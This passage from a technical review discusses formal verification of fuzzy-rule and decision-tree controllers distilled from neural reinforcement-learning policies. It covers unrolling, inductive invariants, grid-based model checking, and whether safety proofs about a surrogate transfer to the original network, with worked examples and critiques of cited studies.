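This is never negative, so the direction is correct. But when h is above 0.25, the turn gets weaker as the other drone gets closer. At a relative heading of 162° and 90% of the maximum closing speed, the turn rate is 0.5 at 185 m and 0.32 at half that distance. Cook and colleagues multiply the result by 1.58 because the original turns were too weak to avoid some collisions, especially head-on ones.

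Another problem is that the controller averages the turns it calculates for each nearby drone, so a left turn to avoid one drone and an equal right turn to avoid another cancel out. The system prevented a collision in every test with only two drones, so averaging may have contributed to the failures in the fleet.

In their 2020 safety-corridor study, Arnett and colleagues also checked single decisions, and a controller that met all four of their requirements could still hit a wall. Suppose a drone is 50 m from a wall, flying towards it at an angle of 60°, and its tightest turn has a radius of 120 m. It starts to turn away at once, as required, but would have to move 60 m closer to the wall before flying parallel to it. Henry and colleagues summarise the study as verifying navigation within a safety corridor, which a reader could easily mistake for a proof that the drone stays inside.

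A check of whole runs needs three additions to the controller's formula:

- a model of the environment, which gives the possible next states for each state and action
- the set of states in which a run can start
- the set of unsafe states.

The model also needs a time step short enough not to skip over a collision. Cook and colleagues count a collision when two drones come within 60 m of each other. At the maximum closing speed, drones flying head-on are within that distance for just under two seconds. A model with a two-second step could therefore have one state before the collision and the next after it.

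Some rule bases do not need checks on behaviour over time. For the turbofan model of Henry and colleagues, checking single predictions is enough, because the model calculates each one from 13 current sensor readings and does not control the engine.

### Unrolling a run

A water tank is a simple example. Let x be the difference between the water level and its target, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Three rules control a pump:

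- If the level is low, then pump in 0.8.
- If the level is right, then do nothing.
- If the level is high, then pump out 0.8.

With triangular membership functions that peak at −1, 0 and 1, the pump setting is u = −0.8x. In each step, the level changes by half the pump setting plus an unpredictable inflow or outflow d between −0.1 and 0.1. The next level is therefore

x′ = x + 0.5u + d = 0.6x + d.

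Suppose the tank starts at its target, and the designer wants the level to stay within 0.2 of it. In bounded unrolling, the solver uses a separate variable for the level after each step, links the variables with the equation above, and searches for a run that violates the limit. No such run exists for three steps, because the level can rise to at most 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196 above the target after the first, second and third steps. After a fourth step it can reach 0.2176, so the solver finds a violation with d = 0.1 at every step. A proof that covers only three steps therefore does not show that the tank is safe.

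The number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of cells. The pendulum controller has 36 cells, so there are up to 36¹⁰ (about 3.7 × 10¹⁵) sequences of ten cells. Most of them are impossible because the pendulum cannot jump from one end of its range to the other. If each cell led to only three cells, there would be 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences of ten cells from a given starting cell. A solver can take a long time to rule out the impossible sequences, even though it does not go through them one by one.

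The formulas also become more complicated. In the earlier cart example, the controller's output contains the product of position and velocity. If the velocity changes the position and the push changes the velocity, a formula for the velocity in terms of the starting state can have degree 2 after one step, 3 after two and 5 after three. The degrees follow the Fibonacci sequence and can reach 144 after ten steps. Giving each step its own variables avoids the long polynomials, but the solver must then solve ten linked sets of equations.

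### Invariants

Induction can prove safety for runs of any length with only one copy of the controller. The engineer looks for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- Every step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.

For the tank, the levels with |x| ≤ 0.5 meet the third condition, because the next level is at most 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4 from the target. If the tank starts within this range and only levels outside it are unsafe, the tank stays safe forever. The Lyapunov check on the pendulum also tested a condition on single states instead of checking whole runs.

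Now suppose the designer claims that |x| ≤ 0.2 is an invariant. This is false because x can reach 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.22. The solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.2 with d = 0.1. If levels up to 0.5 are acceptable, the designer can choose a wider invariant. The bound |x| ≤ L is an invariant if 0.6L + 0.1 ≤ L, so L must be at least 0.25.

If the level has to stay within 0.2, the designer must change the controller. A different invariant cannot prove the claim, because the unrolled run showed that a tank starting at its target can exceed this limit. Increasing the two pump settings from 0.8 to 1 gives x′ = 0.5x + d. Then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the original claim is true.

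A failed induction step does not always mean that the system is unsafe, because the counterexample may start from a state that no run can reach. Suppose the tank's sensor reports the level one step late. The pump then reacts to the previous level, y, and the next level is x − 0.4y + d. The state now includes both x and y, and the designer claims that both always stay within 0.5. A solver could return the counterexample x = 0.5, y = −0.5 and d = 0.1, which leads to a level of 0.8. But if earlier levels were also within 0.5, the level could rise from −0.5 to at most −0.2 in one step, so it could not reach 0.5.

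A method called k-induction rules out such false alarms by looking further back. It assumes that the last k states were safe and that each followed from the one before, and then checks the next state:

| k | Levels assumed to be within 0.5 | Highest possible next level | Induction step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | fails |
| 2 | 3 | 0.52 | fails |
| 3 | 4 | at most 0.48 | succeeds |

The first k states of every run need a separate check. If the tank starts at a steady level within 0.5, so that x and y are equal, the next two levels are within 0.4 and 0.3. The first three states are therefore safe, which completes the proof for runs of any length.

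JKind uses k-induction, although the StarCraft proofs gave it no successive states to link.

The designer could also keep ordinary induction and add two conditions to the invariant for the delayed tank: |x − 0.4y| ≤ 0.4 and |0.6x − 0.4y| ≤ 0.3. These limit where the level would be after one and two steps without disturbance. With them, one step is enough for the proof. The conditions are hard to think of because they are not directly apparent from the three rules.

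The new conditions have slanted borders, so the invariant is not a box. Invariants for most systems with momentum are not boxes either. In the cart example, no box that includes positive velocities can be an invariant, because a cart at the highest position moving outwards leaves the box in the next step. The rule base loses some of its advantage here, since the corner check works only for boxes. The tank equations are linear, so linear programming can still check the slanted invariant. An exact check for the cart would need a solver that handles polynomials, because the cart's output contains a product.

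### Replacing the state space with a grid

Another approach is to round every variable to a grid, which leaves a finite number of states. A model checker starts from the initial states, calculates all their successors and stores each new state. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. With 100 values per variable, there are 10,000 possible states for two variables and 100 million for four.

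*A model checking technique for the verification of fuzzy control systems* (Intrigila, Magazzeni and colleagues, 2005) applies this idea with a modified version of the model checker Murphi that supports finite-precision real numbers and can call C functions. Engineers can therefore use an existing simulator as the model of the environment, instead of translating it into solver constraints and risking mistakes.

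The researchers compare their technique with cell-to-cell mapping, an older method that divides the state space into cells and works out which cell follows each one. Such a map can show which starting cells lead to the target and which lead elsewhere, but it can include only a limited number of cells. The Murphi technique explores many more states but gives less information about the system's overall behaviour.

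*Stability Analysis of Switched Fuzzy Systems Via Model Checking* uses a model checker to study the stability of systems built from Takagi-Sugeno rules, because suitable Lyapunov functions are hard to establish.

A proof on a rounded grid applies only to the rounded model, because rounding can hide what happens between the grid points. Suppose the tank's pump is off and the level rises by 0.04 in every step. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, a level of 0 becomes 0.04, which the model rounds back to 0. The level therefore never changes in the model, but the real level passes 0.5 after 13 steps. A finer grid would reveal this drift but could miss a slower one.

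A sound method uses boxes instead of points and connects each box to every box that any of its states could reach. For the rising tank, the box from 0 to 0.1 maps to the range from 0.04 to 0.14, which overlaps the next box, so the model checker can follow the drift to the unsafe levels.

Checking with boxes can produce false alarms. With the pump on and no delay, a tank that starts at its target never gets as far as 0.25 from it. Suppose the designer wants to prove a limit of 0.3 using boxes 0.2 wide. The box from 0 to 0.2 can lead to 0.22, which lies in the box from 0.2 to 0.4. That box includes values above 0.3, so the proof fails. With boxes 0.1 wide, the proof succeeds, because the box from 0.2 to 0.3 leads to at most 0.28.

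A rule base with triangular membership functions, the product and constant consequents is well suited to this method. If the environment's equations are also multi-affine, the corner argument gives exact limits for each variable in the next state. Suppose the cart's position changes by 0.1v in each step and its velocity by 0.1 times the push. For positions from 0.5 to 0.6 and velocities from 0 to 0.1, evaluating the four corners gives a next position between 0.5 and 0.61 and a next velocity between −0.048 and 0.056. If the boxes are 0.1 wide, the model checker connects this box to four boxes, including itself.

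The cart's whole range has 400 such boxes, which share 441 corners, so a computer could build the model almost instantly. With six variables there would be 64 million boxes, and a typical box might lead to 64 others. The number of boxes depends on the environment's variables and the width of the boxes, so a shorter list of rules would not reduce it.

### Decision trees in Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues gave an early demonstration of closed-loop proofs for distilled policies in 2018. Their policies were decision trees, not fuzzy rule bases.

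They first verified a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces between three walls and a paddle that moves along the bottom of the screen. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. VIPER distilled a neural policy into a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses.

Their proof combined unrolling with an invariant. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so a trip down and back up takes at most 40 steps. The researchers used Z3 to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within that time. If it does, the same argument applies to its next trip, and the tree never loses. Forty copies of the tree and the game are therefore enough to prove this for games of any length. Both the tree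 and the game are piecewise linear, so the formula contains no products of variables.

Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball can get past it. The original neural network did not fail in this case, although it could have failed in others that nobody checked. Bastani and colleagues found two separate repairs, adding a tree node that chose a safer action in the problematic region or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle changes the environment instead of the policy, an option engineers rarely have outside a game.

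The cart-pole proof is more limited. The tree has one test and two possible actions, pushing the cart left or right. All four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole never leans too far while the cart moves to the right, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step run. The proof also relies on a linear approximation of the cart's motion and does not account for the approximation error. A pole that starts almost upright has little time to fall in ten steps, so the proof is weak evidence about the rest of the run.

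They also tried to prove that a cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that the pole settles upright rather than only staying up. Neither the first tree nor the neural network was stable, although the tree had a perfect score. They therefore distilled a new tree, with linear formulas in its leaves, from a conventional control method. Optimisation software took 3.9 seconds to find a Lyapunov function proving that this tree is stable. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the motion and covers all states within 0.03 of zero.

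The stability argument has a gap as printed. It calculates a stable region for the linear formula in the leaf that contains the upright position, then keeps only the part inside that leaf. But a run could start in this part, cross into the other leaf and come under a different formula. The proof needs an invariant region entirely inside the leaf.

*VESPA (2026)* cites later studies, from 2023 and 2024, that extend verification to decision-tree policies in continuous time and to policies made of many trees.

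A fuzzy rule base could replace the tree in the Pong proof. The formula would stay piecewise linear if the rules used the minimum and constant consequents, but using the product would add polynomial constraints in each of the 40 copies.

### How much of the advantage remains

A simpler controller can reduce only the part of the verification time spent on the controller. If the environment accounts for half of the total time, even a controller that took no time to verify would only halve the total.

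Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, converted ReLU networks that choose between discrete actions into decision trees that choose the same action in every state. The comparison is useful because the controller's form changes but its behaviour does not. Each test in the tree checks whether a ReLU unit is on or off, or which of two actions has the higher score, and the conversion leaves out branches that no input can reach. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network in MountainCar, which has two state variables, but at most twice as fast in CartPole, which has four. Two tasks are too few to show that the environment caused the difference, but they show that the benefit of a simpler form can vary widely. The speedups that Tian and colleagues measured also varied widely, although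 the same software handled the environment for every controller.

The advantage of a rule base also depends on the verification method. With Murphi, the controller can be an ordinary C function that the model checker calls for one state at a time, so a neural network would work just as well, although a rule base might run faster. With boxes, a rule base has exact limits at the corners, but a network verifier also benefits from narrow boxes because fewer ReLU units remain undecided. The rule base's advantage should be greatest in proofs by induction, where the solver has to handle a wide range of states at once.

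Fuzzy blending may have an advantage over trees when a verifier follows sets of states from step to step. Chang and colleagues note that controllers with discrete actions tend to amplify the errors of such methods. If a set extends across the border between "push left" and "push right", the verifier has to follow both actions, and the two results can be far apart. A fuzzy controller with a gradual output avoids this, as does a neural network with a continuous output, but a rule base that chooses the highest-scoring action does not.

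For many small control tasks, a rule base probably makes closed-loop verification somewhat faster but does not make an infeasible proof feasible. It can help more when the original network is large and the environment has simple equations and few variables. If the equations of motion contain sines, many variables or sudden contacts, most of the verification work remains after a rule base replaces the network.

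Checking a controller's behaviour over time requires a model of its environment, however simple the controller is. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the real Atari version of Pong, so for that game they could check only the robustness of their decision tree, not whether it always wins.

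## What a proof about the surrogate says about the original policy

A proof about a surrogate covers only the surrogate. If engineers distil a neural policy into rules and verify the rules, but then run the neural policy, the controller in use is unverified. The proof extends to the neural policy only if someone also shows that its outputs stay close to those of the rules wherever the property applies.

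### When a proof transfers

Suppose the outputs of the surrogate and the original policy differ by at most ε for every input in some region, and the property requires the output to be at most L there. If the surrogate's output never exceeds L − ε, the original's output never exceeds (L − ε) + ε = L, so the original satisfies the property. If L is a lower limit instead, the surrogate's output has to be at least L + ε for the same conclusion to follow.

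The nine-rule cart controller must output at most −0.2 whenever e is at least 0.5 and v is at least 0. Its highest output in that box is −0.4, which leaves a margin of 0.2. Any neural policy that stays within 0.2 of the rule base throughout the box therefore meets the same limit. A bound of 0.25 would not guarantee this, because the neural policy could then output −0.15 at (0.5, 0), where the rule base outputs −0.4. A policy within the looser bound might still meet the limit, but proving that would require a different argument.

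Only differences in the unsafe direction can break the limit, so a neural policy that pushes the cart left much harder than the rule base still meets it. The margin also varies within the box. At (1, 1) the rule base outputs −1.0, so the neural policy's output could be 0.8 higher there and still meet the limit.

The bound on the difference between the surrogate and the original policy should be for the region that the property covers, since a bound for the whole input range can be too loose. The four-rule surrogate of the toy car network differs from the network by up to 0.03. For gaps of at most 30 m and closing speeds of at least 16 m/s, the surrogate brakes at 0.827 or more. This is only 0.027 above the required 0.8, so a bound of 0.03 is slightly too loose to prove that the network also meets the requirement. Within this region, the difference is 0.12x₁(1 − x₂), which is at most 0.12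 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0072, small enough to prove that it does.

The surrogate and the original policy will almost always differ somewhat, because a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, while product terms such as ev make a rule base's output curved. A property that the surrogate only just satisfies will therefore rarely transfer to the original policy in this way.

For policies that choose the action with the highest score, the margin has to be twice as large, because if every score can be off by ε, one action's lead over another can shrink by 2ε. In the earlier example, "push left" beats "do nothing" by at least 0.2, so the original makes the same choice if each of its scores differs from the surrogate's by less than 0.1. If a surrogate copies only the chosen actions, it has no comparable scores, so the engineer has to show that the two policies always choose the same action in the region.

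Counterexamples are much easier to transfer than proofs, because the engineer only has to run the original on the input that broke the surrogate.

### Why fidelity is not such a bound

Distillation studies usually report fidelity instead of ε. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) measures fidelity as the percentage of states with matching actions, as Araballi and colleagues do. Because fidelity is an average over a sample and ε is a maximum over a region, a good value of one does not guarantee a good value of the other.

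Suppose a neural policy's output is always 0.1 higher than the cart rules' output. Its fidelity is 0% if only equal outputs count as a match, but the proof still transfers because the margin is 0.2. Now suppose a different neural policy copies the rules exactly, except that it pushes right with a force of 1 whenever e and v are both above 0.95. For states spread evenly over the box, its fidelity is 99.5% and its average error is 0.01. But near (1, 1) it pushes the cart further off course at full force, where the rules would push it back. Recorded runs could easily miss this fault, because a good controller seldom lets the cart get that far out while it is still moving outwards.

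Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose measuring the maximum deviation between a model and a reference model that people regard as safe. They search a "certification set", which should include every input the model could conceivably receive, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. For two decision trees, the calculation is exact and quick because each leaf has a constant output, so a program only has to compare the pairs of leaves that overlap. They have no such efficient method for neural networks. They warn that a large deviation calls for investigation but does not prove danger, since one model may have learned a useful pattern that the other missed.

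Fidelity also predicts performance poorly. One of Qian and Zhao's surrogates for the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* matched its original policy in 82.9% of states but played badly, while a surrogate for *Road Runner* matched in only 54.7% and outscored its original. The 81.48% fidelity of the 16 triangular rules for Lunar Lander is therefore little evidence of how well they land.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a neural policy into a decision tree with 100 leaves. The policy reconnects parts of a simulated power grid to relieve overloaded lines. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. But in one episode it briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its thermal limit, which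 would not show up in average results.

The two grid policies also relied on different inputs, the network mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded and the tree mainly on how the grid was connected. A proof that the tree acts correctly for a certain set of connections is therefore weak evidence about the network, which may act differently for the same connections when a line is overloaded.

The surrogate and the original policy may agree on every sampled state and still disagree on rare ones. If they disagree in a fraction p of states, n independent samples all agree with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large samples. Medical researchers use the same formula to estimate how common a side effect could be at most when no patient in a trial has had it, as *Statistical design considerations for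 pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains.

If 20,000 samples contain no disagreement, the limit is 0.015% of states. Over a run of 200 steps, the chance of a disagreement can reach 200 × 0.015% = 3%, which may be too high for a safety-critical system.

This limit holds only for the distribution that the samples came from. If the samples were recorded from a drone flying in calm weather, the limit does not apply to storms. The samples also have to be independent, and successive states of the same run are not. Counting whole runs rather than single states avoids this problem. If the policies agree throughout 100 independent runs, the 95% limit on the share of runs with a disagreement is about 3%.

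### How differences grow over a run

If two policies agree in 97.9% of steps and their disagreements are independent, they agree throughout a 200-step run with probability 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%. Runs contain 4.2 disagreements on average, and about half have one within the first 33 steps. After a disagreement, the original may enter states that the surrogate would never reach, so a proof about the surrogate's runs may no longer apply to the original.

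In practice, disagreements often cluster. If they came in bursts of 42, about 90% of runs would have none, and the fidelity would still be 97.9%. Many disagreements are also harmless, for example when a drone can pass an obstacle safely on either side. The fidelity figure alone does not show how many runs differ or how much the differences matter.

When the outputs are continuous, small differences can push the two runs apart gradually. Let d be the distance between the surrogate's state and the original's state at some step. At the next step, the distance is at most Kd + gε, where:

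- K is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states when the surrogate controls both
- g is the input gain, the furthest that a change of 1 in the policy's output can move the next state.

The bound ε has to hold in every state the original visits. If both runs start in the same state, the distance between them after T steps is at most gε(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵀ⁻¹). For K = 1.05, g = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.005 × (1.05⁵⁰ − 1)/0.05, or about 1.05, after 50 steps. The surrogate would have to stay at least that far from every unsafe state for its proof to apply to the original. This is hardly possible on a track that runs from −1 to 1, like the cart's.

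The result depends heavily on K:

| Lipschitz constant K | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 13.05 |
| 1.10 | 0.08 | 5.82 | 689 |

These are worst-case limits, and real runs may stay much closer together. If K is below 1, old errors decay faster than new ones accumulate, so the distance never exceeds gε/(1 − K).

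An invariant can extend a proof about the rules to the neural policy for runs of any length. When the three rules control the water tank, a level within 0.5 of the target is within 0.4 after the next step, which leaves a margin of 0.1. The level changes by half the pump setting, so a neural policy whose setting differs from that of the rules by at most 0.2 can shift the next level by at most 0.1. Under any such policy, a tank that starts within 0.5 of the target stays within 0.5. The 0.2 bound must hold at every level within 0.5 of the target, including levels the tank rarely reaches.

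Measuring the error only on recorded runs can be misleading even if the system is stable. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study learners that have recorded runs but don't know the equations of motion and can't query the original policy at other states. They prove that for some stable systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error on its own runs that is exponentially larger, in the length of the run, than its error on the recorded states. In their construction, the learner cannot tell from the recordings which of two systems it faces, and a policy that imitates the recorded actions well will destabilise one of them.

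For discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial, as in the T²ε bound of Ross and colleagues. Distillation can also avoid the worst case for continuous actions, because engineers usually have a simulator and can query the original policy in any state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that sufficiently varied recordings can help too.

Policies that perform equally well may still behave differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a neural policy that balances a pole on a cart. The original network has two layers of 256 units and outputs a force between −3 and 3. The surrogate is a decision tree with a maximum depth of 7. They added noise to the network's actions while recording the training data so that the tree could also learn to recover from near-failures.

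The tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, matching the network's perfect score. But the network held the pole almost still with small, smooth corrections, whereas the tree switched rapidly between left and right pushes. The tree can output at most 128 different forces, so it could not make equally fine corrections. Under its control, the pole settled into a limit cycle, swinging between two angles. A proof about this swing would describe a motion that does not occur under the network. A fuzzy surrogate with a gradual output would avoid the abrupt switching, but its runs could still differ from the network's.

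Al-Tamari and Kadour's 50 successful runs show only, with 95% confidence, that the tree fails in less than about 6% of runs from similar starting states. They do not mathematically prove that the pole's motion stays bounded, as the paper claims. The reported angles also conflict, because the pole supposedly swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians although a run fails at 0.209. Al-Tamari and Kadour note that a stability guarantee would require a bound on the difference between the network and the tree, but they measured only the average error and the correlation.

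### Verified trees for a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) distilled neural policies into decision trees, verified the trees, and then tested whether the results transferred to the original policies. Results verified on a fuzzy surrogate would also need to be tested for transfer.

In the main experiment, five simulated drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves up, down, left or right. It also sends one of 128 messages to nearby drones.

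Each drone's tree was trained on 100,000 decisions recorded in 1,000 runs. Trees that used only the raw observations matched the neural policies in 78.2% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal then added inputs such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received, which raised agreement to 97.9% on 20,000 separate decisions. With about 1,800 internal nodes each, the resulting trees are much larger than the rule bases in the earlier examples.

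Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability of events in systems with random behaviour. To keep the model small, they checked the drones in pairs and replaced the other drones with random behaviour estimated from 1,000 further runs. The sum of the pairs' collision probabilities is an upper limit on the probability that any two drones collide, provided each pair's probability is correct.

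The check took 52 minutes, and the model satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The two properties it failed concerned how often it captured all targets (43.8% of runs instead of the required 50%) and how often it divided the drones into different roles (68.8% instead of the required 75%).

Two of these results contradict each other as printed. One property that passed requires the drones to capture at least three targets in at least 70% of runs. There are only three targets and every run ends within 200 steps, so capturing at least three targets is the same event as capturing all targets within 200 steps, which had a probability of 43.8%. Either one of the results is wrong or the paper leaves out part of a definition.

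To test the transfer, Farooq and Iqbal ran the original neural policies in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six of the 18 properties:

| Property | Tree model | Original policies | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Always keeping a minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| Capturing at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
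| Capturing all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The paper concludes that the safety properties transfer to within 0.6 percentage points, but it tests only three of the five, omitting the two about deadlocks and staying in communication range. In all six rows, the original policies did better than the model predicted, which is encouraging, but the method doesn't guarantee it. Each difference is also larger than the margin of error printed beside it, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the differences.

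Only part of the argument is a proof:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The trees imitate the neural policies | estimated from 20,000 decisions |
| The PRISM model makes the same tests as the trees | exact translation, except for one group of inputs that comes from an approximate lookup table |
| The model replaces some of the trees' actions with random ones | rates estimated from the same 20,000 decisions |
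| The model represents the drones outside each pair | estimated from 1,000 runs |
| Each pair in the model has a certain collision probability | calculated with PRISM |
| The sum over all pairs limits the total probability | proved, if the probabilities for the pairs are correct |
| The original policies behave like the model | estimated from 10,000 episodes, for six properties |

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verified an abstraction, not the neural policies. Their best evidence about the original policies is the simulation, in which about 0.2% of episodes had a collision. That estimate doesn't depend on the trees. The PRISM result adds a model that engineers can inspect and question, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the original policies.

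They also give an upper bound on the original policy's probability of failure over H steps. If a surrogate disagrees with the original in a fraction ε of decisions, this probability is at most the surrogate's plus Hε. Here the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which they point out is useless because no probability can exceed 1. For a team of five drones, the sum must include every drone's decisions, which raises the bound to about 21. Proving a collision probability below 1% this way would require each tree to agree with its neural policy in at least 99.9993% of decisions. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 430,000 independent samples with no disagreements.

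The error accounting contains a mistake. Seven drones form 21 pairs, and their collision probabilities add up to 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points, and conclude that the result is well below the 1% threshold. But the allowance alone exceeds 1%, and adding the 0.41% gives 2.09%. With five drones and ten pairs, the same allowance per pair gives 0.3% + 0.8% = 1.1%, so the calculation does not support the main result either.

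The allowance of 0.08 points may be too large for a single pair. It is the amount by which the collision probability changed in a test that halved the data on the other drones. This was probably the whole team's probability, because no single pair among the seven drones has a probability above 0.042%. If the test used five drones, which form ten pairs, the change was about 0.008 points per pair, and applying that to all 21 pairs among seven drones would raise the total only to about 0.58%. The conclusion could therefore be correct, but this calculation doesn't prove it either, because the change in one test is not an upper limit on the error.

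Farooq and Iqbal explain the close match on safety by noting that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells. These close-range disagreements make up about 0.15% of all decisions. But the relevant rate for collisions is how often the tree and the neural policy disagree during close encounters, which depends on how common those encounters are. If close encounters account for 1% of all decisions, the two disagree on about 15% of those decisions.

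### Certifying the difference

Guaranteeing the transfer requires proving that the difference between the two policies' outputs stays below ε. This proof has to include the original network, so it can be hard even for the simplest surrogate. For example, if the surrogate has a single rule that always outputs 0, a verifier has to prove that the network's output lies between −ε and ε throughout the region. This is an ordinary network verification problem, which distillation was supposed to avoid.

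Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking rules against the network they came from is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, the same complexity as proving a safety property. Each rule states that whenever the network's input meets one condition, its output meets another. The result holds for conditions on single inputs, conditions with slanted borders, and conditions of the form "at least three of these five statements are true".

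Wurm also considers fuzzy rules such as "if x₁ is big and x₂ is small, then the output is big", but he interprets them as monotonicity statements, meaning that the output must not fall when x₁ rises and x₂ falls. Checking this is coNP-complete too. He leaves out membership functions and blending, so the result doesn't directly cover a fuzzy rule base that computes a number. The single-rule example shows that certifying such a rule base can be just as hard.

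Wurm also shows that if a finite list of rules with fixed conditions and output ranges determines a ReLU network's output for every input, the network must be constant. If the network is not constant, there is a small box of inputs in which its output changes but each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. Wurm shifts the inputs slightly inside this box to produce a different network, which still satisfies every rule because its outputs in the box are all values that the old network already produced there. A fuzzy rule base does determine one output for every input, because it blends its rules with a fixed formula, but this is the surrogate's output, and the original policy's output is known only to within ε of it.

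Similar results exist for comparing two neural networks, which is relevant when the surrogate is also a network:

- *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving that two ReLU networks differ by less than ε is coNP-complete.
- *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) shows that finding an input for which two networks prefer different actions is NP-complete.
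- *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether two networks compute exactly the same function takes only polynomial time if both have one hidden layer. For any larger fixed number of layers, it is coNP-complete.

The easy case is of little use for distillation, since a surrogate is rarely an exact copy.

These are worst-case results, and for a small network a solver may find a good bound quickly. But if a solver can bound the difference between the rule base and the original network over a region, it can often check the safety property on the network directly, with a formula that leaves out the rules. Certifying the surrogate is more useful when the same bound can be reused for many properties. It can also help with long runs, because a fifty-step check would need fifty copies of the rule base, each with an error of up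 to ε, instead of fifty copies of the network.

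## Making the guarantee hold for the controller that runs

Engineers have four ways to get a guarantee about the controller that runs. They can run the verified rules instead of the network, prove a bound on the network's error, use verified rules to check the network's actions during operation, or check the network in every state it can reach.

| Remedy | What the guarantee covers | Cost | When it fails |
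|---|---|---|---|
| Run the rule base | the rules | performance may drop | the rules cannot do the task well enough |
| Run the network with a proved error bound | the network, for one region of inputs | a network verification for each region | the bound is too loose, or an input leaves the region |
| Run the network and let verified rules override it | network and rules together | both run at every step | no safe action is left, or the environment model is wrong |
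| Query the network in every reachable state | the network, within a finite model | time and memory grow with the number of states | there are too many states, or real inputs lie between them |

### Running the rule base

If the rules themselves control the system, the proof already covers the controller in use. Engineers can keep tuning the rules as long as they repeat the check. Performance may suffer, although the decision tree for the power grid kept the grid running longer than its neural network did.

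Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, measured how much performance is lost when a neural network is distilled into decision trees. Their network, with hidden layers of 200 and 100 ReLU units, controlled a simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid and collected 159 passengers on average in 1,000 steps. A single distilled tree collected 147, and a set of 100 trees collected 158. The trees therefore performed nearly as well as the network, but Z3 found runs in which distilled trees made the taxi hit a wall or circle forever without collecting anyone. Neither failure had occurred in numerous simulations.

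The researchers then required the taxi to visit a gas station every 30 steps, which the network had never been trained to do. They built a new controller by solving a game rather than repairing the tree by hand. One player picks the situation, and the other picks the taxi's action. The second player must satisfy the requirement whatever the first does, and earns a point for each action that agrees with the tree. The best strategy is a controller that meets the requirement by construction, follows the tree where it can, and does not need the network at run time.

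This controller collected 122 passengers, 23% fewer than the network. Part of that loss comes from meeting the requirement, since the network never stops for fuel. A controller built from a small forest of five trees collected only 96, although the forest on its own had done better than the single tree. The best-performing surrogate is therefore not always the best starting point for a safe controller.

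### Keeping the network and bounding its error

If a network performs much better than any small rule base, engineers may prefer to keep it. They then need a proved error bound, which ordinary distillation does not provide. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had no such bound, so they used their distilled trees mainly to search for interesting runs. With the trees, Z3 took at most half a second to find each run of six to nine steps, and 77 to 90% of these runs also occurred under the network. When they gave Z3 the network instead, a search for a two-step run timed out after 20 minutes.

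They suggest a surrogate that outputs a set of actions for each state. If the network's action is always in that set, a proof that covers every action in the set also covers the network. They leave building such surrogates to future work.

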